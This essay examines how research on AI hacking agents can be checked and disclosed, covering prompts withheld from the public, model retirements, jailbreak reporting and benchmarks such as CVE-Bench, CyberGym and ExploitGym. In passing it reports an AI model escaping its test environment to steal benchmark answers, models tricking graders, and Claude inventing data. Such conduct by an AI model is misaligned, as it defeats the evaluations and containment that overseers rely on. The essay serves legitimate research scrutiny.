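| Test material may have been in the training data | 47 | 10 | Four of the 15 flaws were older than the end of GPT-4's training data, and the agent exploited all four |
| Results may depend on a prompt that does not suit every model or task | 23 | 5 | The group describes one prompt but tested ten models |
| Findings about one model stretched to cover others | 34 | 5 | Only GPT-4 succeeded, while the title refers to language-model agents in general |
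| Model version not fully identified | 62 | 0 | The group names only "GPT-4" and the end date of its training data |

Fang and colleagues dealt reasonably well with the risk that GPT-4 was recalling flaws from its training. They reported that the agent exploited 9 of the 11 flaws (82%) disclosed after its training ended, so it can't have relied mainly on memory. But this check does not rule out copying from the web, because a search tool can find pages written since then.

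The second pitfall, *prompt sensitivity*, affects the comparison between models. Evertz and colleagues say it occurs when researchers use the same prompt for every model and experiment, or a prompt that does not explain the task well enough. GPT-4 scored 87% and the other models zero, which Fang and colleagues saw as a possible "emergent capability", an ability that appears only once models become powerful enough. If they refined their prompt on GPT-4, the prompt might explain some of that gap.

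Fang and colleagues ran the two OpenAI models through one service and the eight open models through another. The difference in service can't explain the whole gap between GPT-4 and the other models, because GPT-3.5 used the same service as GPT-4 and still scored zero. Fang and colleagues thought the weaker models were much worse at using tools. With the traces, outsiders could check whether those models chose bad attacks or wrote commands that the scaffold could not parse.

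Evertz and colleagues did not run a new experiment on prompt sensitivity because earlier researchers had already studied it extensively. Their count of 23 papers therefore shows how many teams took the risk, but not how many got a wrong answer.

To test the effect of model versions, researchers gave models a secret key, told them to protect it and then tried 1,000 times to trick them into revealing it. One release of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.6% of attempts, and the next release did so in 16.1%. Three releases of GPT-4 Turbo stayed between 1.8% and 2.3%. The choice of release can therefore matter a great deal or hardly at all, and if a paper gives only a vague model name, readers cannot know which without testing the releases.

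Readers can infer that the April agent probably used either gpt-4-1106-preview or gpt-4-0125-preview. Fang and colleagues give 6 November 2023 as the end of GPT-4's training data, which matches the "1106" in the first model's name. The group named the second model in a later paper, and it cost the same per token as the April model.

Evertz and colleagues recommend that researchers report the exact model version, how and on what date they accessed it, the prompt format, and the settings that control the model's output. Researchers can report most of this in a few lines.

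### What publication would not have fixed

Even when researchers publish everything they control, the model they used can become unavailable. OpenAI shut down both of the likely GPT-4 releases on 26 March 2026, according to *Deprecations*, its list of products being retired. That was the third day of the conference at which Zhu and colleagues presented their revised paper, which relies on one of those releases. A later notice gave gpt-4-1106-preview a second shutdown date, in October, but a user pointed out in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that the model was already unavailable.

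Teams that were more open have the same problem. The table shows the status, as of early December 2026, of the OpenAI models used in several hacking-agent studies.

| Study | OpenAI model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| One-day flaws (April 2024) | An unspecified GPT-4 release | Both likely releases shut down in March 2026, and the remaining GPT-4 releases of that period in October |
| Teams of agents (2026 version) | gpt-4-0125-preview | Shut down in March 2026 |
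| The early version of Cochise (2025) | o1 and GPT-4o | o1 shut down in October 2026; the last standard GPT-4o releases are due to go in January 2027 |
| *CVE-Genie* (2026) | o3 and o4-mini | o4-mini shut down in October 2026; o3 is due to go on 11 December |
| *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) | GPT-5.1 Codex Max and GPT-5.1 Codex | Both shut down in July 2026 |

If the Illinois group had released its code and prompt in April 2024, other teams would have had almost two years to rerun the experiment on the original model. A release now would come too late for most of them. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown, but they have to ask its sales team. Anyone can still download the eight open models, but those scored zero, so rerunning them would not help check the 87% result.

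The April code would not run today without changes either. The agent used OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for setting up and running agents, which OpenAI scheduled for removal on 26 August 2026. Rewriting the 91 lines of code for the replacement would be easy, but the new agent might behave differently. For example, the old service limited how much text a tool could return, so the agent could not read some long web pages in full and had to pick out individual buttons and forms.

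A prompt can disappear along with the service that stores it. In *Recovering an Assistant's instructions after the Assistants API shutdown*, a forum user reported that the service had closed the day before and that every attempt to read the instructions for a help bot now failed. The user had no other copy. The Illinois group may well have kept its prompt elsewhere, but researchers who offer to share material on request can do so only if they still have it.

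The web has changed too. Even with the original model and code, an agent searching for these flaws today could find exploits and discussions that did not exist in early 2024, and it might succeed because of them. The old traces are the only record of the pages the first agent opened, and they remain useful after the model is no longer available.

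## What advance notice to model providers achieves

The Illinois researchers withheld their prompts from the public, but they told OpenAI about the February and April 2024 results before publishing them. A provider controls the model and can see how customers use it, so it can act on such a warning in ways nobody else can, though outsiders rarely learn whether it has.

### What each side does

A useful notice gives the exact model release, the targets and the success rate, with enough of the prompts or logs for the provider to repeat the result. Anthropic asks people who report a problem with a model's behaviour to include enough detail to replicate it. In its papers, the Illinois group says only that it shared its findings, so OpenAI may or may not have seen the prompts it wanted kept private.

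Once notified, the provider can train later models to refuse such requests, although security staff make the same requests when they test their own systems. It can add a *classifier*, a program that screens prompts and replies for signs of an attack, and a researcher's traces would be good training examples. It can also ban accounts that misuse the model, though their owners may open new ones, and reserve its most capable models for vetted customers. None of these measures affects competitors' models or open-weight ones.

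In return, the provider may ask the researchers to keep some of the material private, as OpenAI did in 2024.

There is little public sign that the Illinois notices changed what OpenAI's models would do. The group's agents were still exploiting flaws with GPT-4 in June 2024, but this is weak evidence because they probably used a January 2024 release, which training a later model to refuse would not have changed. The group's later test with o3 is more informative. OpenAI released o3 more than a year after the first notice, and it still carried out the attacks. OpenAI may have improved its monitoring in ways this test would not reveal, or made an exception for the researchers' account.

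### No patch and no publication date

OpenAI's policy on assigning CVE numbers (OpenAI, 2025) sets out a fairly clear process for handling ordinary flaws in its software. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within three business days. It then investigates, asks the finder not to publicise the details while it works on a fix, and agrees a timeline for disclosure once a fix or "sufficient mitigation" is in place. The policy excludes problems with a model's behaviour, such as *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get past its safeguards. OpenAI directs those reports to other channels.

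A hacking agent doesn't fit this sequence, as the table shows. The middle column covers *prompt injection*, where an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as an email.

| | Flaw in a software product | Prompt injection against particular products | A model's general skill at hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can act | The vendor | The vendor of each product | The provider, for its own model only |
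| What counts as a fix | A patch that removes the flaw | A filter or redesign that blocks the attack, perhaps only partly | Nothing agreed; the same skill is useful to defenders |
| When the finder can publish | After a patch or an agreed period, often 90 days | After the vendors have had time to respond | No obvious date |

OpenAI's newer bounty programme for safety problems pays for certain kinds of report, including prompt injections that work at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). It considers other flaws case by case if they offer a direct path to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A model's general skill at hacking has no such steps, so this programme does not cover it either, and a request to withhold the evidence until the problem is fixed could last for ever.

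*Defusing Explosive Prompts*, a September 2026 preprint on prompt injection, shows how researchers can withhold material for a limited time. Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) had not finished notifying the affected vendors when they posted it, so they published only overall success rates. They are withholding their dataset, the program that generates their test prompts and all product-specific details until every affected vendor has been notified and has had "a standard remediation window". In the meantime, vetted researchers can request the generator for defensive work. The preprint doesn't give the window's length in days, which leaves some room for delay, but a vendor cannot block publication by doing nothing, because the condition is that it has had time to fix the problem, whether or not it has done so.

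Researchers who build hacking agents could set a similar limit, though any date would be somewhat arbitrary. They could also agree to review the decision when the provider retires the model. OpenAI has already retired the model behind the April agent, so nobody can misuse it through the company's service. The prompts might still work on other models, but the group and OpenAI could at least have reconsidered the request.

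OpenAI and Anthropic both allow themselves more freedom when they find flaws in other people's software than they give outside researchers who report flaws to them. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), the company reports privately at first but does not commit to strict timelines. It may publish without the vendor's consent if attackers are already using the flaw or the vendor has not acted diligently. OpenAI's policy for incoming reports does not give outside researchers these exceptions.

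Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. But its bounty policy, last changed in May 2026, bars them from revealing even the existence of a flaw until they have written confirmation, and sets no deadline for that confirmation. For flaws that its own models find elsewhere, Anthropic aims to share details after 90 days or after a patch, according to the security company VulnCheck. VulnCheck also counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day deadline without publication.

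Deadlines matter because many vendors do not fix a flaw promptly even when they can. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, or 12%. Some of those notices were probably recent, but if finders always had to wait for a patch, much of this information might stay private for years.

Providers can also loosen confidentiality terms. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that Anthropic at first required the organizations testing its Mythos model to keep their discoveries confidential, but relaxed the rule after critics said that smaller organizations were being left exposed. Anthropic, quoted in Tech Brew, said that its partners had asked for the original terms and that it adapted them "as the program has matured". OpenAI's request to the Illinois group, by contrast,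 was still in force in 2026, two years after the first notice.

### How often researchers give notice

Few researchers who build hacking agents report contacting a provider. Happe and Cito audited 54 papers and found three whose researchers had told a provider about dangerous capabilities. The Illinois group's April paper is presumably one of them. Nine papers (17%) described deliberately bypassing a model's safeguards, and none reported telling the provider. Researchers in another three papers chose models with weaker safeguards.

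Some of the nine teams may have told a provider without mentioning it, and Happe and Cito say that they are pointing out a gap in reporting, not accusing anyone. They suspect that researchers don't report a bypass because they see it as an ordinary by-product of getting the agent to work. The practice goes back to the two early studies that Happe and Cito used for their citation search, one of which was their own. It was about as common in peer-reviewed papers as in preprints.

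If the papers reflect what researchers did, they notified providers in the cases where notice was least useful. A provider can test a specific bypass, train its classifiers to recognize it and check later whether it still works. News that a model is good at hacking is harder to act on, and the provider may already know. Anthropic, for example, has tracked its models' hacking abilities since late 2022, according to Logan Graham, who leads the team that does this. He testified at a US congressional hearing, whose record is the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

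Providers' bounty programmes may discourage people from reporting jailbreaks. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty and runs only occasional private campaigns for particular types of harm. Anthropic pays for reports of some flaws in its classifiers, but it directs jailbreak reports from its main bounty programme to a separate email address, and it lists a different address for them on its voluntary commitments page.

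### The provider's mixed motives

A provider has a real safety reason to ask for secrecy, especially when a prompt includes wording meant to stop the model from refusing. It also has a commercial interest in how people describe its product. The Illinois group has not quoted OpenAI's reasons, so outsiders can judge the request only by what it covered.

In 2024, by the group's account, OpenAI asked it to withhold its prompts but not its finding that GPT-4 had exploited 87% of the flaws. This suggests that OpenAI was not trying to hide bad news, though the result may not have been bad news for the company. The finding might worry regulators, but it might also impress customers, because nine other models scored zero.

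Whatever the motive, the request to withhold the prompts also protects OpenAI from scrutiny. Without them, outsiders can't run the same agent on a later model to see whether the company has reduced the danger.

Researchers who want to challenge a provider often depend on it for access to the model, and sometimes for legal protection. Anthropic's bounty policy promises not to sue people who look for flaws in good faith, but Anthropic decides who qualifies in its "sole determination". This makes it the judge in any dispute with its critics, though no company could sensibly promise immunity to everyone who claims to be a researcher. The programme excludes jailbreaks and harmful outputs, so someone testing a hacking agent can't be sure the promise applies.

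Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* suggests that AI developers tell one another about significant risks and ways to reduce them, much as software companies do with flaws. This would be more useful than a private notice to one provider, because a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may also work on another's. It would not help an outsider check the claim behind a warning.

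Happe and Cito want a common practice for reporting bypasses that gives providers enough time to respond before the details become widely known. They also want researchers to cover these reports in their papers' ethics statements. They do not say how long providers should get. Conferences would be well placed to set the period, since all six security conferences whose rules they studied reserve the right to reject papers on ethical grounds. A conference deadline would also stop a company with a stake in the result from deciding when the evidence comes out.

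### When the provider is the author

The conflict of interest is greater when a provider reports on its own model. On 13 November 2025, Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to spy on companies and governments. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group built a framework around Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and connected it to open-source hacking tools. The group targeted about 30 organizations and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

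The case shows what a provider can do. Graham testified that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack activity. Over the next ten days, it banned the accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers. Only Anthropic had the usage records needed to do all this. Its response still came too late to prevent the successful break-ins.

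Critics objected that the report contained almost nothing they could check. It included no *indicators of compromise*, clues such as internet addresses or file fingerprints that defenders can search for on their networks. The Stack pointed out that the report also named none of the open-source tools. A month earlier, the security firm Volexity had published indicators in its own report on a suspected China-linked group that used language models.

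In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont says Anthropic's report contained no "actionable intelligence". Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted more detail, including prompts, code samples and failures. Without that detail, Easterly wrote, defenders could not tell which tasks AI had sped up and which ordinary tools could have done as well.

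Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. It did not want to share them with the public. Graham later testified that the recipients included other leading AI labs.

This reply partly answers Beaumont, because partners with an agreement could search their networks, but other organizations could not. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid showing the attackers what it knew, but the case for secrecy is weaker here than for an agent's prompt, because nobody can learn to hack from a list of suspicious addresses. The reply does not answer Easterly, because indicators can't show how much of the work Claude did.

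The 80 to 90% figure is hard to interpret even if it is accurate, because Anthropic never defines the unit. It variously describes the figure as a share of "tactical operations", of "tactical work" and of the whole campaign. The figure does not seem to be a share of time. In the report's two worked examples, Claude worked for one to six hours and the human operator for 2 to 20 minutes. People therefore accounted for 1 to 14% of the combined time, mostly less than the 10 to 20% that Anthropic attributes to them.

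The figure may also leave out the work of building the framework, which people did and which Klein called the hardest part of the system. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its summary from saying that Claude made thousands of requests per second to saying that it made thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". Anthropic had cited the speed of the attack as proof that the AI was working autonomously. A few requests per second is too fast for a person typing, but an ordinary script could easily make them.

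Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta released such models. Anthropic also used the report to argue that Claude's abilities were crucial for cyber defence, a conclusion that helps it sell Claude. On the other hand, few companies would want to announce that spies had used their product. Anthropic also admitted in the report that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, and Graham told Congress that the attackers had used no fundamentally new techniques.

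The announcement influenced policymakers before outsiders had publicly verified it. Thirteen days later, three Republican committee chairmen cited its findings when they asked Anthropic to testify, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). At the hearing in December, Graham called for more government testing of AI models, better sharing of threat intelligence and continued limits on China's access to advanced chips.

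Graham was under oath, which gives the account more weight than a press release, but nobody else can use it to measure Claude's share of the work. Rohlf's complaint about the Illinois papers also applies here, because Anthropic was using evidence that outsiders could not examine to argue for restrictions on others. Anthropic could have met much of the objection without publishing any prompts, by defining its percentage and letting an independent investigator calculate it from the logs.

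## Ways to check results without releasing everything to everyone

Giving an independent investigator private access to the logs is one form of *controlled access*. People who favour such arrangements think there are options between full release and secrecy. Researchers can show material to only some people, release part of it, or release it later.

Happe and colleagues suggest overseeing hacking agents with a system similar to biosafety levels. Their model is the life sciences' approach to *dual-use research of concern*, which is work that someone could misuse to make a biological weapon. Before a tool was published, a review board would assess how easily it could spread, and researchers would test the most dangerous tools only in isolated environments. Happe and colleagues also see a flaw in the comparison, because the expense of setting up a biological laboratory keeps most people out,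 while an agent costs so little to copy and run that one careless recipient could undo a restriction that had worked for years.

Controls can also hinder the people who check results. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms exports, added software for breaking into computers to its list of controlled items. Researchers and software vendors objected that this hampered routine work such as reporting flaws across borders. The United States declined to implement the rule as first written, and the participating countries later narrowed it.

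### Material on request

A researcher who shares an agent on request gives the recipient nearly everything a public release would. The recipient can read the prompt, rerun the agent and switch off its web search. Everyone else has to trust someone the researcher chose.

The Illinois group offered its 2024 prompts this way, and it does the same with the reference exploits for *CVE-Bench*, its later set of 40 targets. On the project's GitHub page, Zhu and colleagues publish one exploit as an example and offer the rest on request. They want to prevent *data contamination*, which occurs when a model has seen the answers to a test during training, rather than misuse. This should make vetting simpler, because a recipient only has to keep the exploits off the web.

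Szczepaniak and colleagues offer their prompt generator to vetted researchers and describe it well enough for others to build something similar. It combines 32 sentence patterns, 10 condition words, 24 triggers and 104 malicious instructions into about 800,000 possible prompts. Four of the seven models they tested are open-weight, so an outsider whose request for the generator fails can still try a re-implementation on those four.

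None of these offers includes figures for how many people have asked for the material or received it, so a sceptic can't tell whether a request is likely to succeed. The researchers may ignore a request, lose the files or decide that a persistent critic is not a suitable recipient. They could reduce these risks by naming someone outside the team to decide on requests, setting a deadline for replies and publishing the number of refusals.

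### What conferences require in 2026

A conference has more leverage than a sceptic who emails researchers to ask for their code and prompts, because it can refuse to publish the paper. All the leading security conferences have adopted artifact policies in recent years, according to *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost* (Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues, 2026).

USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy* requires authors to share code, data and other artifacts publicly and permanently, and allows the conference to reject papers that don't comply, even after acceptance. But the conference's other documents allow exceptions. The call for papers requires authors who can't make artifacts available, during review or after publication, to explain why in an appendix on open science. Under the *Submission instructions*, authors must justify withholding when they submit the paper, and the reviewers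 decide whether the reason is good enough. Authors who promise artifacts and then fail to deliver them lose their acceptance.

The conference's ethics rules pull in the other direction, though not very hard. Happe and Cito tabulated the 2026 ethics rules of six security conferences:

| Item in the ethics rules | Required | Conditional or encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| A separate, titled ethics section | USENIX Security, IEEE S&P | ACM CCS, NDSS |
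| An analysis of who is affected | USENIX Security | ACM CCS |
| An analysis of benefits and harms | USENIX Security, IEEE EuroS&P, NDSS | IEEE S&P, ACM CCS |
| Measures to reduce harm | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P, ACM CCS, NDSS |
| A discussion of misuse | None | USENIX Security, ACM CCS |
| Coordinated disclosure of flaws | None | USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, ACM CCS, NDSS |

The sixth conference, ACM AsiaCCS, has only a sentence or two on ethics, and Happe and Cito found none of these items in its rules.

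None of the items requires authors to keep a dangerous tool private. Even USENIX Security, which has the most demanding rules, lets authors list risks they have not reduced. A paper can therefore withhold its agent and still satisfy both sets of USENIX rules, if its authors present restricted release as a way to reduce harm in the ethics section and persuade reviewers in the open-science section that this is a sufficient reason.

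It is hard to predict whether reviewers would agree to a request to withhold material. USENIX tells authors who are unsure to contact the conference's chairs beforehand. A narrow request would probably have the best chance. The danger of releasing a prompt might justify withholding it, but could hardly justify omitting the success rate for each target or the exact model version.

There is little precedent. All the declared refusals in Happe and Cito's audit came from outside its peer-reviewed sample, and most of the audited papers predate the 2026 rules. USENIX's rules do not apply to the computational linguistics conference that accepted the Illinois group's revised June paper.

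Most papers in the audit would not have met the new ethics rules. Only 37% had a separately titled ethics section, and 7% weighed benefits against harms and stated a decision to go ahead. Happe and Cito expect future authors to comply mainly by writing more about harm, which is easier than preventing harm. They want conferences to ask explicitly about the conditions of release.

Other conferences have similar requirements. The 2026 paper template for ACM CCS includes one appendix on open science and another on ethics, and refers authors to USENIX Security's ethics policy. IEEE S&P has a committee that evaluates artifacts and awards badges to papers. It offers to accommodate artifacts that can't run easily on public research infrastructure, but this exception is for technical difficulty, not for artifacts that are dangerous to share.

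### Confidential review

An artifact committee could also examine an agent that the public never sees. USENIX's call for papers mentions availability during review separately from availability after publication, so authors could give the committee access to the agent while arguing against public release. The committee would rerun the agent and report whether it reproduced the result.

A conference that checked withheld code privately would need a new kind of badge for it. According to USENIX Security's *Badges*, written for the 2025 conference, the "Artifacts Available" badge requires permanent public access. The committee member doing the check would also need access to the model the agent used, a budget for the model fees and somewhere safe to run attacks.

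The committee would be more useful if it checked the traces from the original runs to see whether the April 2024 agent copied its exploits from the web, since a rerun would not settle that question.

Readers would also have no way to follow up, because they couldn't try a confidential artifact themselves. USC Information Sciences Institute's *Even verified cybersecurity research artifacts can be hard to reuse* describes a study of artifacts that had earned a badge for reproduced results. As the title suggests, a committee's success does not guarantee that the next researcher will find the artifact easy to use.

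### Public tests for private agents

Researchers can keep an agent private and still test it on a public benchmark. Outsiders can then inspect the targets and the grader, and run their own agents for comparison. This is better than a company testing a private agent on its own benchmark. Happe and colleagues cite one such case, in which XBOW reported success rates of up to 84.62%.

*CVE-Bench* gives outsiders the vulnerable applications, the graders and the default prompts. An agent succeeds if it achieves any of eight outcomes, such as reading a secret database table or logging in as the administrator. The rules forbid attacking the grader or guessing passwords by brute force. The Illinois group's 2024 papers gave readers no comparable list of what counted as cheating.

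In the original tests, Zhu and colleagues reported a best score of 13%, or about five of the 40 flaws, for teams of agents given a description of each flaw and five attempts. An agent designed for capture-the-flag tasks scored 2.5%, or one flaw. The group's revised June paper reports that a team of agents without descriptions scored 42% on 14 flaws the group had selected itself. The comparison is loose because the two tests may have used different models, but it suggests how much a success rate depends on the choice of targets.

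The group has kept the code for its team of agents private, so the 13% appears to be the score of a private agent on a publicly available test. Outsiders can check whether the test is sound, but they can't verify that the agent achieved that score.

Open graders let outsiders find mistakes. In *The CVE-Bench Grader Gap*, Bulanek (2026) reports that on several targets the grader returned a server error and the benchmark recorded a failed attack. Bulanek founded a company that sells security testing and was evaluating an agent on the benchmark, so the company might well benefit from a correction. An agent's own report of a critical flaw doesn't prove that its attack worked. But the grader is public, so anyone can investigate the complaint.

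*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is much larger, with 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. The agent receives a description of a flaw and the unpatched source code, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. The benchmark runs this input on the program before and after the patch, and counts a success only if it crashes the unpatched version but not the patched one. Each task has a working solution, which the agent does not receive at any of the four difficulty levels. The developers of Claude, Kimi and GLM have reported CyberGym scores for their models.

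Outsiders have repeated one of the benchmark's results. Inspect Evals' *CyberGym* describes a version built for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. In May 2026, GPT-4.1 solved 11.6% of all 1,507 tasks on this version, compared with 9.4% in the original paper, a difference of about 33 tasks. An exact match was unlikely because the new version gave the model a different scaffold and no internet access, but the result still confirmed that GPT-4.1 could solve roughly a tenth of the tasks.

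The outsiders had made their own mistake before that, when an earlier version of their code tested the wrong input. They declared all of that version's results invalid in a public list of changes. Independent checks also need review, which is easier when their code is public.

The size and cost of a benchmark limit who can check results on it. The CyberGym task files take up about 240 gigabytes, and the full set of programs needed to run them takes up about 10 terabytes. Wang and colleagues spent more than $40,000 on model fees for their tests. An outsider with less money can run a small subset, but will get a less precise result.

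### Who could repeat the ExploitGym results

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) shows that a public benchmark is not enough if the public can't use the models. It tests whether agents can turn 898 known flaws into working attacks, given an input that triggers each flaw. The flaws are in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel, and V8, which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. All had patches before they entered the benchmark. *When the Model Cheats by Hacking the Exam* (Huang, 2026) reports that the code is public under an open licence, along with 869 of the 898 tasks.

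The design avoids some of the problems with the April 2024 study. A proxy blocks the agents from searching the web, and each agent has to obtain a secret string it can't read without breaking in. AI judges then read the trace to decide whether the agent used the intended flaw. This last step matters because GPT-5.5 obtained the string in 210 tasks but used the intended flaw in only 120 of them.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview came first with 157 successes, followed by GPT-5.5 with 120. Through programmes for approved security researchers, OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests for these tests. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on, the filters stopped GPT-5.5 before its first action in 88.2% of cases, and it made no progress towards an attack in the rest.

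An outsider with an ordinary account would therefore have scored about zero, and might have concluded that the published result was false. Only people OpenAI admits to its programme could fairly try to repeat it. The paper mentions no special access for Gemini 3.1 Pro or GLM-5.1, so their results may be easier to repeat, but these models solved only 12 and 4 tasks respectively.

Mythos's winning score is even harder to check because Anthropic ran the tests itself. Mythos also had an instruction file that the other models lacked. Its only AI judge was Anthropic's Claude Code, while other companies' models had a second judge, with people settling disagreements. When Wang and colleagues compared the judges with human experts on 58 successful attacks, Claude Code made two mistakes, both times crediting an agent with using the intended flaw when it had used another.

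Those two mistakes were among 28 attacks that had used the wrong flaw, an error rate of about 7%. At that rate, Mythos would have received credit for about five attacks too many, and it would still have ranked first without them. Readers can make this estimate only because the paper reports who ran the tests and how often the judge was wrong.

These programmes control access to the model instead of the agent. They let serious researchers test dangerous abilities without making those abilities available to everyone. They also let a provider decide who can check claims about its own product.

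A benchmark's private answers also need protection. Huang reports that in July 2026, an OpenAI model being evaluated on ExploitGym broke out of its test environment and stole answers from Hugging Face.

### Testing by an independent body

A government institute can get access that an ordinary critic can't, and it has no product to sell. Happe and colleagues report that Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

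To interpret such a result, readers need details such as whether the network had active defenders and how much access the model had at the start. A company could disclose these details too, but readers have more reason to expect disclosure from a tester with nothing to sell. Readers still have to trust AISI's account of the runs, and AISI needs the company's cooperation to test a model without safeguards.

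These tests check what a model can do, not what an academic team's private agent adds to it. An institute could test the agent's contribution too, by running the agent and a simple public scaffold on the same new targets with web search switched off. New targets have no published exploits to copy, so this would avoid most of the problems with a confidential rerun. But an institute that has to test each new generation of leading models may not want to spend a week on a university prototype.

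### Partial, delayed and sealed records

Researchers can also publish some of the evidence without involving a committee or an institute. A redacted trace could settle much of the argument about the April 2024 agent. It would keep every search, the address of every page opened and the outcome of each attempt, but remove the attack code. Readers could then see whether the agent had visited a page with a ready-made exploit. The trace would also have to include the instructions about web search, so that readers could tell whether the agent had followed them.

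Publishing edited transcripts is a weaker check because the researchers choose what to remove and which runs to show. The ExploitGym paper includes a shortened trace of one successful attack, which shows how the agent worked but not how typical that run was. ExploitBench, another set of tests on V8, publishes full transcripts of both successes and failures, including runs in which the model tricked the grader. Publishing only the failures would not always be a safe compromise, since Wang and colleagues warn that a skilled attacker could finish an attack that an agent had left incomplete.

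Delay works best when it has an obvious end point. If the ExploitGym tests reveal a new flaw, Wang and colleagues will withhold the related material until a patch is available or the standard 90 days have passed. They don't have to delay the rest of the benchmark.

Researchers could tie an agent's release to the progress of public agents, since there is no patch to wait for as there is with a software flaw. They would test their agent and the best public one on the same open benchmark every few months, and release theirs once the public one had caught up. They would also need to set a release deadline well before the provider was due to retire the model, so that others had time to rerun the work.

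A *cryptographic hash* lets researchers prove later that they had a particular file when they published. The hash is a short string calculated from the file. Changing even one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. Researchers publish the hash with the paper and keep the file private. If they release the file later, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the file is the same.

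The file should also contain a long random string. Otherwise, someone could guess the contents and check the guess against the hash. Suppose the file said only how many of the 13 successes had used a copied exploit. There are just 14 possible answers, so a reader could hash them all in an instant. With the random string *r* added to the message *m*, the researchers publish

*c* = H(*r* ‖ *m*),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that one string follows the other. They reveal both *r* and *m* when they are ready.

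In April 2026, Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. A company that makes such a claim before vendors have patched the flaws can publish a hash of each report immediately and the report itself after the patch. Readers can then confirm that the company had the report when it made the claim.

A hash can't show that a file's contents are genuine or oblige anyone to release the file, but it becomes more useful when an auditor is involved. The April study had 75 runs with descriptions of the flaws. If the researchers had published a hash of every trace, an auditor could have asked to see 15 chosen at random, and the researchers could not have swapped in better ones. If they had altered ten traces before hashing them, the auditor would have had about a 91% chance of receiving at least one of those, but might not have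 noticed the alteration.

| Arrangement | What someone can check | Who can check it | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material on request | Almost everything, including a rerun | People the researchers approve | The researchers refuse, don't reply or no longer have the files |
| Confidential committee review | Whether the result returns, or the answer to a specific question | A few reviewers, for a short time | The rerun repeats the original mistakes, and readers can't follow up |
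| Public benchmark, private agent | The targets, rules and grader | Anyone with the equipment and access to the models | The private agent's own score remains unverified |
| Independent testing | Whether a model or agent succeeds on new targets | The testing body | The body lacks time, or the provider denies it access |
| Redacted traces | What the agent searched for, opened and attempted | Anyone | The researchers remove the important part or show unusual runs |
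| Delayed release | Everything the researchers kept | Anyone, eventually | The date never comes, or the model has gone by then |
| Published hash | That a file has not changed since the hash appeared | Anyone, once the researchers release the file | The file was false from the start, or the researchers never release it |
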